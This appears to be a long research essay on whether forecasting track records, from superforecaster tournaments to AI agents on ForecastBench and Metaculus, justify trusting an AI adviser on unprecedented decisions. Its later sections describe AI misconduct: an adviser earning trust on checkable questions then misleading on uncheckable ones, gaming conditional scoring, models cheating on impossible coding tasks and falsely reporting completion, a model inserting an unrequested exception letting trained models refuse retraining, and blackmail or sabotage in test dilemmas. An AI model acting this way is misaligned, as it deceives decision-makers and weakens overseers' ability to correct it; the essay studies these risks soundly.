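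Taleb's mathematics establishes that a good record on yes-or-no questions does not show that a forecaster understands how large a disaster could be. It leaves open whether forecasters can do better than guessing at the chance of one. His objection is also much weaker when a question already covers the worst case. Human extinction is the largest possible death toll, so a forecast of its probability leaves out no larger disaster. The 2022 tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity, so the average toll could be at most ten times the threshold. Organizers can narrow this range further by asking about several thresholds at once. Tetlock and his co-authors accept that estimating extremes would require forecasts of whole distributions and scores that punish missed rare events, such as the logarithmic score.

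Tetlock and his coauthors have established that people who set priorities among disasters rely on probabilities and would benefit from good ones. They have not shown that superforecasters can supply good probabilities for disasters. In 2022 they wrote that nobody had tested whether their methods produce teams that can handle extreme risks.

### Judging forecasts without outcomes

If outcomes come too late or too rarely, organizers need another way to identify good forecasters. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warn in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that tournaments are poorly suited to the subject because feedback is slow and good substitutes for long-run outcomes are hard to find. Researchers have nevertheless tested several proxy measures for judging forecasts before their questions resolve.

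The simplest measure is how close a person's forecasts are to the crowd's. Witkowski and colleagues compute the Brier score with the crowd's forecast in place of the outcome, after pushing the crowd's average away from 50% (an average of 70% becomes 84%). The idea is that a crowd is usually more accurate than its members, so a person who is often close to it is probably accurate too.

One study used data from the third year of the Good Judgment Project to test whether closeness to the crowd's forecasts can identify the better of two forecasters. It compared 210 pairs who had answered at least 60 of the same questions. With 30 questions, closeness to the crowd identified the better forecaster an estimated 73% of the time, compared with 82% for scores based on the real outcomes. With four questions or fewer, closeness to the crowd did slightly better than the outcomes, presumably because luck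 has a large effect on so few results.

Atanasov and Himmelstein review a later study in which 175 people forecast 11 events in politics, economics and public health. The closeness of a person's forecasts to the crowd's correlated at 0.66 with their accuracy on the same questions and at 0.44 with their accuracy on different ones. This measure was slightly better at identifying poor forecasters than strong ones.

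Proxy scoring, which judges forecasters against the crowd's forecast, works only if the crowd's errors have no consistent direction. Suppose the true chance of some disaster is 10% and the crowd says 1%. A forecaster who says 1% gets a perfect proxy score, and one who correctly says 10% gets a worse one. More questions with the same bias would make the wrong ranking look more certain. In the 2022 tournament, proxy scores on AI progress would have rewarded forecasters who shared the crowd's underestimate. A variant called surrogate scoring allows for a biased crowd, but its users must first estimate the bias, which is hard without any outcomes.

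For its distant questions, the 2022 tournament used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting other forecasters' answers. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) tested the method on 1,284 people recruited online. In early June 2021, the participants forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, including COVID-19 cases, oil prices and the weather. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three groups. One group could win prizes for accuracy, another for matching a panel of superforecasters, and the third by lottery.

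| Group | Median error, main measure | Median error, whole range of forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Prizes for accuracy | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Prizes for matching superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Prizes by lottery | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

The figures are in standard deviations, and lower is better. On the main measure, people who tried to match the superforecasters were as accurate as people who tried to be right, and both groups beat the lottery group. On the second measure, which used five points from each person's range of possible values, those who tried to match the superforecasters did slightly worse than those who tried to be right (*p* = 0.03).

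The experiment shows that reciprocal scoring motivates people to make an effort. It doesn't show that the people with the best reciprocal scores are the most skilled, which someone choosing between forecasters for the year 2100 would need to know.

Karger and colleagues describe how reciprocal scoring can fail. Suppose three people are paid only if they agree on how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They could all answer zero without thinking, all answer 100 million after a quick web search, or all do serious work and answer 500 million. Each outcome is stable because anyone who gives a different answer loses the prize. The researchers show that participants will settle on the careful answer if everyone knows that at least one of them always works hard, and if people who work hard expect to reach the same conclusion.

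Private knowledge is another problem. A forecaster who has read an important article in a language few others read has an incentive to leave it out of her answer if she thinks the other group has missed it. The proposed remedy is to use large teams. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is only about 0.5%. But a large team doesn't help if everyone misses the article for the same reason, such as trusting the same experts.

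Their answer to the worry about biased groups is to recruit people with strong records, so that nobody has a reason to expect bias. This is sensible for questions that resolve within months, but using it to estimate the chance of an unprecedented catastrophe assumes that a strong record carries over to such events.

Checks of logical consistency avoid shared error because they compare a person's forecasts with each other and with the rules of probability. For example, the chance of extinction by 2100 can't be lower than the chance by 2050, or higher than the chance of any broader catastrophe that includes it. Atanasov and Himmelstein's review reports that errors of consistency correlated with errors of accuracy at 0.68 in one study. In another, scores on a test of consistent reasoning correlated with accuracy at 0.39 for a 9-item version and 0.50 for an 18-item version. In a third, people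 who skipped questions that had no correct answer were more accurate on other questions (a correlation of 0.46).

These are respectable correlations, but consistency can only rule out forecasts that contradict each other. Someone who gives a disaster a 0.1% chance each year should give it a 9.5% chance over a century, and someone who gives it a 0.01% chance each year should give it 1%. Both people are consistent, but their forecasts for the century differ by almost a factor of ten.

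An inconsistent forecaster can also be more accurate than a consistent one. In their study of 10- and 25-year forecasts, Tetlock and colleagues point out that people who start with too high a probability may end up closer to the right one for longer periods if they then raise it too little.

Researchers could calculate all these correlations only because the questions resolved. To use the measures on distant or unprecedented events, we have to assume that they are still linked to accuracy there. We would need the same assumption about transfer to trust the track record itself. Proxy measures can help us assess forecasters who have no record yet, but they can't show whether a good record predicts accuracy on questions about the end of the century.

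### Near-term questions about a distant risk

Another approach is to look for events in the next few years that should change people's minds about a distant one. Two groups that disagree about 2100 may also disagree about something that will be clear by 2030.

The Forecasting Research Institute tried this in April and May 2023 and described the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. It recruited 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. The 11 skeptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The 11 concerned participants were all domain experts, whom staff at Open Philanthropy (the study's funder) and members of the effective altruism community had recommended. Over eight weeks of reading, debating and making forecasts, the median skeptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31.

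The main question was how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Between the start and the end, the median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among skeptics and fell from 25% to 20% among concerned participants. The small drop among the concerned was partly due to outside events. Three of the six who lowered their estimates attributed the change to the growing attention that policymakers and the public were paying to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

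If we could replay the century many times, we could easily settle a disagreement this wide. By the logarithmic arithmetic above, about 4 independent centuries would favour the concerned group by 20 to 1 if 20% is right, and about 14 would favour the skeptics by 20 to 1 if 0.12% is right. We get only one century, and if it passes without a catastrophe, that will favour the skeptics by just 1.25 to 1.

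The participants therefore proposed questions that would mostly resolve by 2030, and said how much each answer would change their estimates. One of the best questions was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems (then called ARC Evals), or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The researchers calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of participants from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48, or by about 5%.

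The figure is small partly because, as with forecast dates, a consistent person can't expect new evidence to move her estimate in a particular direction. If the skeptics and the concerned gave the METR question the same chance of a "yes", the average gap between their estimates would normally be the same after the answer as before. Evidence narrows the gap on average only to the extent that they disagree about what it will show. The institute similarly argues that if a single question could settle the dispute, the two sides would already disagree less.

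A particular answer can still matter more than the average suggests. The institute gives examples equivalent in effect to the most informative questions for individual participants. In one, an event with a 20% chance would lower a concerned participant's estimate of the risk from 25% to 6.2%. In the other, an unlikely event would raise a skeptic's estimate from 1% to 3.37%. Even if both events happened, the concerned participant's estimate would still be almost twice the skeptic's.

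Halving the disagreement would take about 13 independent questions that each close 5% of the remaining gap. The real questions are probably not independent, since an AI that seeks power is also more likely to be able to copy itself, but the institute did not measure how closely they are related. The questions that mattered most to the concerned group were about whether researchers learn to make AI systems behave as intended, while the skeptics tended to care more about new lethal technologies and real demonstrations of AI seeking power. Many familiar measures, such as AI's near-term effect on the economy, would hardly have changed either group's views.

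One of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. The researchers think this is mostly because trusted colleagues would change their minds only if something surprising had happened. That is reasonable, but a group's members can then all wait for each other, or all be wrong together, as in reciprocal scoring.

The two groups largely agreed that powerful AI is coming but disagreed about what would follow. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance that AI would surpass people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. The skeptics' median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, and the concerned group's was 2045. The groups gave fairly similar chances of some very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years, 30% for the skeptics and 40%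 for the concerned group.

The skeptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the fact that more intelligent species have often driven others extinct. The skeptics also put less trust in multi-step theoretical arguments. Forecasting elections and ceasefires three months ahead gives people little practice in choosing between such starting points.

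The study had only 22 participants, selected because they disagreed, so it can't rule out that better questions exist. The institute invited readers to find them. Most of the study's questions will resolve in 2030 and show which group better understood AI's development over seven years. The institute leaves open how much more trust that group's estimates for 2100 would then deserve.

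## Do AI systems' forecasting scores carry over to other subjects and longer horizons?

Luck makes any comparison between human forecasters uncertain, because even a keen one answers only a hundred or so questions a year. AI systems can answer far more. In *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) gave 1,417 questions to several AI agents, language models that search and read web pages before forecasting. A typical agent took five or six minutes per question. The most accurate one cost about $0.55 a question, or less than $800 for the full set. Records that long should show much more clearly than human ones whether skill on one subject carries over to another, as long as the system has no access to the outcomes.

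### Keeping the answers hidden

A language model learns from text gathered up to a certain date, called its training cutoff. If a question resolved before that date, the model may have learned the outcome in training. Testers can avoid this by asking live questions, which are about events that haven't happened yet, but then they have to wait for the results. They also can't repeat the test, because the model would find newer web pages on a second run.

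Testers can get immediate results by asking a model about past events that happened after its training cutoff, but the answers can still leak. The developer may have given the model newer text after its main training, or a search engine may return a page that was edited after the event. To prevent leaks through search, Liptay and colleagues at the forecasting company FutureSearch saved about 10,000 web pages for each question and let the agents search only those. The questions dated from October 2025 and resolved by the end of that year. Saving the pages couldn't remove what a model had already learned in training. Claude Opus 4.7, whose cutoff is January 2026, seemed to use knowledge that nobody had in October, so each new generation of models needs a new set of past questions.

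Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, tested whether filtering news by date keeps out later information. For 334 questions, Lu collected news summaries after the outcomes were known and kept only articles published before each question closed. For another 130, Lu collected the news on the day the question opened, when no later information existed. The models' scores on the two sets did not differ significantly. This is mild evidence that date filters work, but the two sets contained different questions, and the comparison could have missed a small leak.

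### The main live test

The Forecasting Research Institute runs *ForecastBench*, a live test that it describes as the only one to compare AI systems with superforecasters. It now releases 500 new yes-or-no questions every two weeks. Half are market questions, taken from the prediction markets Polymarket and Manifold and the forecasting sites Metaculus and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. One was whether a human would set foot on Mars by 2030.

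The other half are dataset questions, which a program writes from templates using published series such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of protests. One asked whether the Philippines would have more riots in a coming 30-day period than its recent average. Each dataset question has eight horizons, ranging from 7 days to 10 years.

The human scores come from a single round in July 2024, when superforecasters and members of the public answered 200 of the questions. The latest AI systems have answered none of those 200, so the organizers adjust every score for difficulty. On a market question they subtract the market's Brier score from the forecaster's, and on a dataset question they estimate difficulty from the scores of everyone who answered it. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger acknowledge in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that this links the newest models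 to the superforecasters only through a chain of older models that answered some of the same questions as each group.

### Where AI systems stood in late 2026

In October 2025, Bastani and colleagues put the superforecasters' adjusted Brier score at 0.081 and that of the best model, GPT-4.5, at 0.101. Extending the trend, they expected AI systems to catch up in November 2026. The systems seem to have done so a few months early. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, combines several models and has another model review their reasoning. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap this large would appear about 41% of the time.

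Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' work and so has a stake in the matter, objected in *Not So Fast* that the institute was comparing steadily improving AI systems with people who had forecast once, two years earlier. The institute acknowledges this weakness and planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026. Early leads can also disappear as more questions resolve. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) notes that four Google DeepMind models were ahead of the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard in March, but three had fallen behind by April.

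Metaculus offers a cleaner comparison, because its professional forecasters and the AI "bots" answer the same questions at about the same time. It chooses the professionals for their records on the site, and picks a team of the ten best bots using other questions from the same season. Each team's forecast is roughly the median of its members' forecasts. The score for a question that resolves "yes" is

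100 × ln(bot team's probability / professionals' probability)

so zero means a tie and a negative figure means the professionals did better. The table gives the averages from Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*.

| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
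| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

At a score of −20, the bots typically gave the actual outcome a probability 18% lower than the professionals did, such as 57% instead of 70%. At −0.3, the difference is negligible and far from statistically significant. Individual professionals still have a slight edge, since four of the ten beat every bot in summer 2026.

Open competition has produced similar results. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI agents held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup in August 2026. De Neufville works with one of the AI companies. The bots laertes, cassi and manticAI held three of the top five places. All three had also been among the stronger bots in the spring tournament, and Cassi's system led the institute's live test. This is some evidence that the best systems keep doing well from one test to another, but all three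 tests mix many subjects and consist mainly of short-range questions.

### From politics to other subjects

Lu's study allows a direct test of transfer between subjects. Lu gave 12 models, all since superseded, the same questions and the same kind of news summaries, and reported each model's Brier score on each of seven subjects. The questions resolved an average of 38 days after the models forecast them.

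Eleven of the 12 models scored better on politics than on economics. The economics questions may have been harder, since Lu points out that many of them split one figure, such as inflation, into separate ranges, so the models' rankings are more useful than their scores for judging transfer. The table shows the correlation between the models' ranking on politics and their ranking on each other subject, calculated from Lu's scores. A correlation of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation.

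| Subject | Rank correlation with politics |
|---|---|
| Health and biology | 0.78 |
| Sports | 0.77 |
| Economics and finance | 0.64 |
| Science and technology | 0.64 |
| Environment and energy | 0.17 |
| Arts and recreation | −0.20 |

With only 12 models, chance can easily move these figures by 0.3. The arts result is based on 16 questions, and the health and sports results on about 30 each. Politics and economics had more than 80 each, so the result for that pair deserves the most weight.

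The correlation between politics and economics scores rises from 0.64 to 0.82 without the model o3-pro, which ranked fifth on politics and last on economics. Its economics score may be a mistake, because almost all of its scores on individual subjects are worse than the overall score Lu reports for it, which can't happen if the overall score is their average.

Much of the remaining link comes from a few models that were better than the others. Three OpenAI models released in 2025 (o3, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini) took the first three places on politics, economics and health. Without them and o3-pro, the correlation between politics and economics among the other eight models is 0.55. A model's rank on politics is therefore a good guide to whether it is in the leading group on most other subjects, but a weaker guide for choosing between models of similar ability. Human tournament forecasters also showed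 a general skill across regions, but they differed in effort and persistence, whereas Lu's models all received the same prompt and news.

### From one kind of question to another

Rankings have changed more when the form of the task changed. In October 2025, OpenAI's o3 was the best model on the dataset questions in the institute's live test, while GPT-4.5 was the best on market questions. GPT-4.5 was mostly copying the recent market prices included in its instructions. Its forecasts correlated with those prices at 0.994 and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions.

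*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) used the test's published data to measure how much seeing the market price helps models. On the test's market leaderboard, always answering 50% scores 50 points and perfect forecasts score 100. The institute had run its own models on the same questions with and without the price. They typically scored 68.1 with it and 51.5 without it. Repeating the price would have scored 70.9. In August 2026, the superforecasters had a score of 75.6 and the best Cassi system had 76.6.

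Of 527 entries with enough resolved market questions to analyse, 442 did significantly worse than the market price. None did significantly better after Dominus corrected for the number of tests, although Cassi and the superforecasters came close. The superforecasters had also seen the prices, and only 57 of their market questions had resolved. Most of the skill on that leaderboard therefore comes from the market, so a high rank there is weak evidence of how a system would do on questions that no market covers, such as most questions about unprecedented events.

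Half of the market questions had prices within five points of 0% or 100%, which implied a nearly certain outcome. The AI systems' typical disadvantage against the market price was smallest on the most uncertain questions, where the price held less information to copy.

Liptay and colleagues found that how AI systems rank also depends on whether they do their own research. They tested four models as agents that found their own evidence, then tested the same models with identical research notes and no ability to search. The table shows the models' average Brier scores.

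| Model | Found its own evidence | Received research notes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.131 | 0.153 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.143 | 0.141 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.151 | 0.156 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.165 | 0.163 |

Claude and Gemini changed places. Claude's lead came from finding better information, which, like human forecasters' frequent updating, should help less at long range.

Scores also varied with the answer format. In the spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus found that the bot team beat the professionals on numerical questions (+3.5), but lost slightly on yes-or-no questions (−2.5) and by more on multiple-choice questions (−5.0). About a year earlier, the bots had done worse on numerical questions than on yes-or-no ones (−23.2 and −14.8). These differences are all uncertain, because the spring tournament had only 27 numerical questions and 9 multiple-choice ones.

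*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute found in a test about a year earlier that AI systems were significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how a Democratic election win would change the chance of a stock market crash, than on ordinary ones. The people Alexander spoke to thought the systems had improved but were still behind top superforecasters. The institute is preparing a new test. The gap matters to anyone who wants advice, because people making decisions usually need to know how the outcome depends on what they do.

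A good conditional forecast may still not show cause and effect. A recession could both get the Democrats elected and lower share prices, so the two would go together even if the election did not hurt prices. The institute is studying this with Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and replay it many times. They can then compare the forecasts with the actual range of outcomes. Even if AI systems do well there, researchers would still have to show that the skill carries over to the real economy.

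Like human forecasters, AI systems have tended to underestimate AI progress. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year.

### Horizons of days and months

Nearly all of this evidence comes from questions with short horizons. Lu's questions resolved after 38 days on average, and Liptay and colleagues' questions resolved within about eleven weeks. Questions in the spring Metaculus tournament could have lasted at most about five months.

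The institute's live test will eventually cover longer periods. In the July 2024 round, the one-year questions came due in July 2025, but the three-year questions come due in July 2027, the five-year ones in 2029 and the ten-year ones in 2034. Superforecasters answered 90 market questions in that round, and the 33 with the longest horizons had still not resolved two years later.

The AI system's scores cover even shorter horizons. The Cassi entry that Dominus analysed is dated 10 May 2026, so when the institute announced parity in mid-July, it could have had results on dataset questions only at the 7-day and 30-day horizons. The difficulty adjustment is meant to make the comparison fair to the superforecasters, whose scores include forecasts up to a year ahead, but it can't show how well the new system would forecast a year ahead.

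Long-range forecasting skill is harder to measure in AI systems than in people. If someone forecast the spread of nuclear weapons in 1997, her 25-year record in 2022 was still evidence of her skill. When the ten-year questions resolve in 2034, the AI systems that answered them will be ten years out of date. Testers can't give old long-range questions to a new model instead, because its training data will include the outcomes. A long-range record will therefore always come from an old system, and it will be evidence about newer systems only if researchers can show that accuracy carries over to them.

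### Where the best agents went wrong

Liptay and colleagues studied which mistakes of judgment the best agents still make. Because a bad score can be due to bad luck, they built a more accurate forecaster as a fairer standard. It combined several runs, corrected known biases and looked at related questions. On the questions that all the systems completed, it scored 0.119, while Claude Opus 4.6, the best single agent, scored 0.130 (lower is better).

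Expert human forecasters then reviewed 130 of Claude's forecasts, including the 5% with the worst scores and the 5% on which it trailed the stronger forecaster by the most. They judged most of the 130 high quality and found significant reasoning errors in 24. The researchers counted an error only if Claude repeated it on a second run.

Some errors concerned forecasting technique. The agent would argue that the most extreme version of an outcome was unlikely, then give too low a probability to a milder version. It sometimes reached a good forecast and then retreated to a more cautious one. It also relied too strictly on base rates after something had disrupted the process that produced them. This last error is the most worrying for unprecedented events, because a disrupted process makes them unprecedented.

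Other errors came from misjudging leaders' incentives or whether they would do what they said. One question asked whether a Nigerian university union would hold a nationwide strike of at least seven days before the end of 2025. The union's president had said that the next phase would be total, and Claude gave a 72% chance. The stronger forecaster gave 30%, because talks had made progress on five of the seven demands and the union usually gave the government a few weeks' grace after suspending a warning strike. The two sides signed an agreement in December, and no such strike took place.

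The researchers also had an AI model rank the features of good forecasting in each written explanation by how prominent they were. Considering how the forecast might be wrong was among the top three features in 38% of the stronger forecaster's explanations, compared with 4% to 10% for the ordinary agents. The stronger forecaster's explanations followed a fixed structure, which may account for part of that difference.

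### Training on past questions

Developers can also train a model to forecast by giving it questions with known outcomes and rewarding good probabilities. The AI company Lightning Rod trained Foresight-32B this way. On Metaculus questions held out of training, it scored 0.179 (lower is better), compared with 0.211 for Qwen3-235B, a model several times larger without this training. Foresight-32B later ranked first on the sports questions of a live benchmark. The forecasting company Mantic trained the open model gpt-oss-120b in a similar way and raised its score on Metaculus questions from the second quarter of 2025 from 38.6 to 45.8 (higher is better).

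These results show that training can help on questions the model has not seen, including live ones. They are weaker evidence about whether skill transfers across subjects or horizons. To measure transfer, a developer would have to, for example, train a model only on politics and test it on epidemics, or train it on three-month questions and test it on three-year ones.

Metaculus adjusted the written instructions for GPT-4.1 to bring the model's forecasts closer to those of the site's human community. The new instructions did better by that proxy measure, but the gain did not carry over to live questions. On about 350 of them, the model averaged 2.8 points with the new instructions and 4.7 with the ordinary ones (higher is better).

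### Many answers, few independent forecasters

AI systems answer so many questions that luck affects their scores much less. On the 1,417 questions, Claude beat Gemini by 0.012, with a 95% interval from 0.002 to 0.021. With 100 questions, about as many as a busy human answers in a year, the margin of error would have been around 0.036, three times the size of the gap. This many answers could even make skill on rare events measurable, if someone can write the hundreds of independent questions needed to tell a 1% risk from a 0.1% one.

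Asking more AI systems the same question adds much less, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose *n* forecasters are equally good and their errors all correlate at *ρ*. Averaging them is then as useful as averaging this number of independent forecasters:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

If *ρ* is 0.5, ten systems count as 1.8 independent ones and a thousand count as 2.0. Copies of one system probably have a much higher *ρ*. Liptay and colleagues ran Claude eight times on 200 questions that an earlier model had found difficult. On 89 of them, all eight runs put the probability on the wrong side of 50%. Some of those outcomes may have been unlikely, or the saved pages may have lacked the key fact, but a ninth run would not have helped in either case.

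A bias shared by copies of a model is also hard to detect by comparing their answers. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, used three agents running on Gemini 3 Pro to decide how 1,499 questions had turned out. The two with identical instructions disagreed with each other 70 times, and each disagreed with the third, which had different instructions, about 100 times. None of the three would have cancelled any question as unanswerable, but a person who checked 100 questions found three that should have been cancelled. The agents had too readily relied on short search results without checking the underlying source.

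Combining different models helps, up to a point. In the test by Liptay and colleagues, the average of four agent runs scored 0.125, better than the best single run's 0.130. In the spring Metaculus tournament, the top bot alone scored −4.5 against the professionals, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Larger teams did worse, partly because they included weaker bots. In summer 2026, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1. Even the leading bots may not be very independent of one another, since ten of the best-placed bot makers who answered a Metaculus survey all used recent versions of OpenAI's GPT-5, and nine of them used GPT-5.4.

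An AI system's forecasting record becomes weaker evidence when the system is updated, a problem with no close human equivalent. New versions usually forecast better. With the same research notes and instructions, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.129 and its predecessor 0.138 (lower is better). In Lu's data, the later version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat the earlier one on all seven subjects, but GPT-4.1 beat GPT-4o on only six and did worse on arts questions. A good record for one version is therefore a reason to expect the next to forecast well on average, but not a guarantee for any particular subject.

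Changing a model's settings can affect its score as much as switching to a new version. In Metaculus's spring tournament, GPT-5.1 averaged 11.3 points per question with more reasoning effort and 4.6 with less. That difference was larger than the gap between first and twelfth place among the site's own bots. All eight models Metaculus tested this way did better with more effort. Outside competitors could also change their bots during the season, so one bot's spring score may combine results from several different systems.

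## How much should a good record raise trust in an AI adviser on an unprecedented decision?

Suppose a company has engineered a soil microbe that feeds nitrogen to crops, so that farmers need far less fertiliser. The microbe spreads from field to field by itself, and nobody has released anything like it before. A government deciding whether to permit the release consults an AI system that has matched superforecasters on questions resolving within six months, and the system recommends approval.

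The record is good evidence of skill, but the decision differs from the questions behind it in several ways.

| | Scored questions | The microbe decision |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon | Up to six months | Decades, since nobody can recall the microbe |
| Similar past cases | Many elections, strikes and price changes | None close |
| Feedback | A score soon after each forecast | Too late to change the decision |
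| Stakes | A slightly worse average score | Possibly ruined harvests |
| Kind of question | Whether a defined event happens | Also what counts as harm, and how much risk is worth taking |

When the stakes are this high, small differences in probability can change the decision. If a disaster would do 500 times as much harm as the microbe would do good, permitting it makes sense only if the chance of disaster is below 1 in 500, or 0.2%. An adviser who thinks the chance is 0.1% and one who thinks it is 1% would give opposite advice. Telling them apart takes hundreds of resolved questions about similar rare events, which a record on elections and inflation does not contain.

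Other parts of the decision have no outcome to score. Officials must decide whether losing a wildflower species counts as harm, and whether the microbe is more like an invasive species or a new fertiliser. The choice of comparison sets the base rate, so it may matter more than any later step. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith calls such work "conceptual research", because people can judge it only by thinking and arguing, with no experiment or proof to settle it before they have to act. Carlsmith includes philosophy, futurism and some political debate, and thinks people have been much worse at agreeing on what is right in these fields than in the experimental sciences.

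### Scoring advice about the option nobody took

Useful advice gives the chance of, say, a food crisis within ten years if the government permits the microbe, and the chance if it refuses. The government can score only the conditional forecast for the option it takes. As *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) explains, an ordinary scoring rule therefore does not ensure that an adviser answers truthfully.

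The table shows two advisers' forecasts of a food crisis, along with the true chances, which nobody would know in practice.

| | True chance | Adviser A | Adviser B |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the government permits | 10% | 30% | 15% |
| If the government refuses | 20% | 20% | 25% |

Only Adviser B ranks the options correctly. The government trusts Adviser A and refuses, which doubles the risk. But A's forecast for refusal was exactly right, so its expected Brier score is 0.16, the best possible, while B's is 0.1625 (lower is better). Over many decisions like this, A would build a better record than B despite giving worse advice, because A's mistakes always concern the option the government avoids.

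*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) calls a forecast "observationally correct" if it is right for the option the decision-maker takes, and "counterfactually correct" if it is right for the options the decision-maker passes over. A's forecasts are observationally correct but not counterfactually correct.

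An adviser who cared only about scores could exploit this gap. Suppose one option carries a 50% chance of a crisis and the other a 99% chance. If the adviser forecasts honestly, the government will choose the safer option, and the adviser should expect a score of 0.25 (lower is better). If the adviser instead claims that the safer option carries a 100% chance, the government will choose the other one, and the adviser should expect a score of about 0.01 for predicting a near-certain crisis. Nobody would find out that the 100% was false. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) explains that ordinary scoring fails in this way whenever the decision-maker always follows the advice and sees only the result of the chosen option.

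Advice can also change the outcome it predicts. Boeken and colleagues give the example of a forecast of rising Covid-19 cases that prompts social distancing and so turns out to be wrong. In their simplified version, any forecast above 50% leads to distancing and few cases, and any lower forecast leads to no distancing and many cases, so no single forecast can be right. A separate forecast for each policy solves this problem, because "many cases without distancing, few with it" is true whatever policymakers do. In the microbe case, a warning about damage to wild plants might lead officials to require monitoring that prevents the damage, and the adviser would then seem mistaken.

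One remedy researchers have proposed is for the decision-maker to choose at random some of the time. Suppose the government follows A's advice nine times in ten and takes the other option one time in ten, and weights each score by the inverse of the probability of choosing that option. A's expected total is then 0.29 and B's is 0.255, so the adviser with the right ranking gets the better score. This could work for routine decisions, such as which job-training scheme to offer. But no government would decide at random whether to release a self-spreading microbe, and even if one did, it would see only one outcome.

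Another remedy is to reward the adviser partly for how well things turn out for the decision-maker. Boeken and colleagues show that adding a suitably scaled ordinary score to such a reward can make honest forecasting the adviser's best strategy. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) goes further, with rules for experts who have a personal interest in which option wins. But offsetting an interest requires some idea of what it is, which is hard to establish for an AI system. These rules also only remove a reason to mislead, and an honest adviser can still be wrong about the option that nobody takes.

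Existing AI forecasting records provide little evidence about conditional advice of any kind. AI systems have done worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, and Liptay and colleagues left conditional questions for a future version of their test.

### Competence is not honesty

A good forecasting record shows that an adviser can be accurate when it expects someone to check. The AI system could tell from the wording that every question in its record would have an outcome. If it had aims of its own, such as gaining influence or favouring its developer, it would still have reason to forecast accurately there, because accuracy earns trust. It could then mislead the government about the microbe, since nobody can check that advice in time.

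A good record can even make it more likely that the adviser is of this kind. Suppose that, before seeing any record, officials give three possibilities the chances in the table. They expect a skilled system to earn an excellent record 90% of the time and an unskilled one 10% of the time. They then see an excellent record.

| Kind of adviser | Chance before | Chance after |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled and honest | 45% | 81% |
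| Unskilled and honest | 50% | 10% |
| Skilled and willing to mislead | 5% | 9% |

The starting figures are invented, but the pattern does not depend on them. The chance of a misleading adviser rises because the record mostly rules out unskilled ones. A skilled adviser is still nine times as likely to be honest as to be misleading.

An AI system can also mislead without hidden aims. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) discusses plans to have AI systems do alignment research, which tries to make AI behave as its developers intend. Developers train these systems partly on human approval. Where human judgment is unreliable, this rewards answers that look right, so the remaining mistakes tend to be the ones reviewers are least likely to notice.

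Bowkis and colleagues also cite developers' tests of what AI systems do when a task is impossible. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on impossible coding tasks 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing them in 29% of samples. Newer models have replaced both, but these tasks resemble the microbe decision because the evidence there may not support any precise estimate of the risk. An adviser that always gives a precise estimate will hide this from the government.

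*Ryan Lundqvist's Shortform* (2026) gives a small example, which Lundqvist calls highly anecdotal. Lundqvist asked Claude Opus 5.5 to help write training text that would make a model accept correction even in extreme cases. Claude added an unrequested exception that allowed a model to decline changes it found abhorrent. Lundqvist noticed only when the trained model never agreed to objectionable retraining in tests, although the same method had worked for other beliefs. Claude later suggested that it had probably copied a common idea, so the exception may have come from habit rather than intent. But no quick experiment would expose a similar unrequested exception in a report on the microbe.

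### Whether trained behaviour carries over

Developers train AI systems to be honest and test whether the training worked. The key question for the microbe decision is whether that honesty carries over to situations unlike the tests. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied a similar question at Anthropic, Claude's developer, in *Teaching Claude Why*. They put Claude in fictional dilemmas where it could achieve its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases.

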